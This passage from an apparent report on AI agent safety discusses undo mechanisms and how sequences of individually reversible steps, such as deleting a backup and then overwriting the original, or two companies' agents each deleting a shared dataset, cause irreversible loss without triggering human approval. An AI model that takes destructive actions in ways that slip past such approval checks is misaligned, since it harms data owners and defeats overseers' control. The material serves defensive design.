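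Bhatia and Neuman also suspect that easy recovery could make developers less careful about preventing mistakes. They have not measured this effect, and researchers still dispute whether safety equipment such as seat belts makes drivers take more risks. They suggest that a system record each action it undoes against the agent's reputation, much as airlines record near misses. This seems useful even if easy recovery doesn't make developers careless, because it would help them notice small failures before a similar mistake causes a permanent loss.

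### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

A sequence of actions can be irreversible even when each action is correctly labeled as reversible on its own. For example, an agent might delete a backup, which it could recreate from the original file, and then overwrite the original, which it could normally restore from the backup. After both actions, the file's original contents are lost.

The software can solve this by checking again before the second step, provided it notices that the backup no longer exists. Using the weakest step's score does not solve it if the software scores both steps before the agent takes either. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme handles one important sequence, in which an agent reads data and then contacts an outside server, but they did not test other combinations in their replay. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences rather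 than by whether a command ran, since restoring a local file does not retract a release that users have already received.

A sequence of actions is harder to check when different agents take the steps. One company's agent might delete its copy of a shared dataset because a supplier has another, while the supplier's agent deletes its copy for the same reason. Each company's software would check only its own agent's action and find that a copy still existed elsewhere, so neither would request a person's approval.
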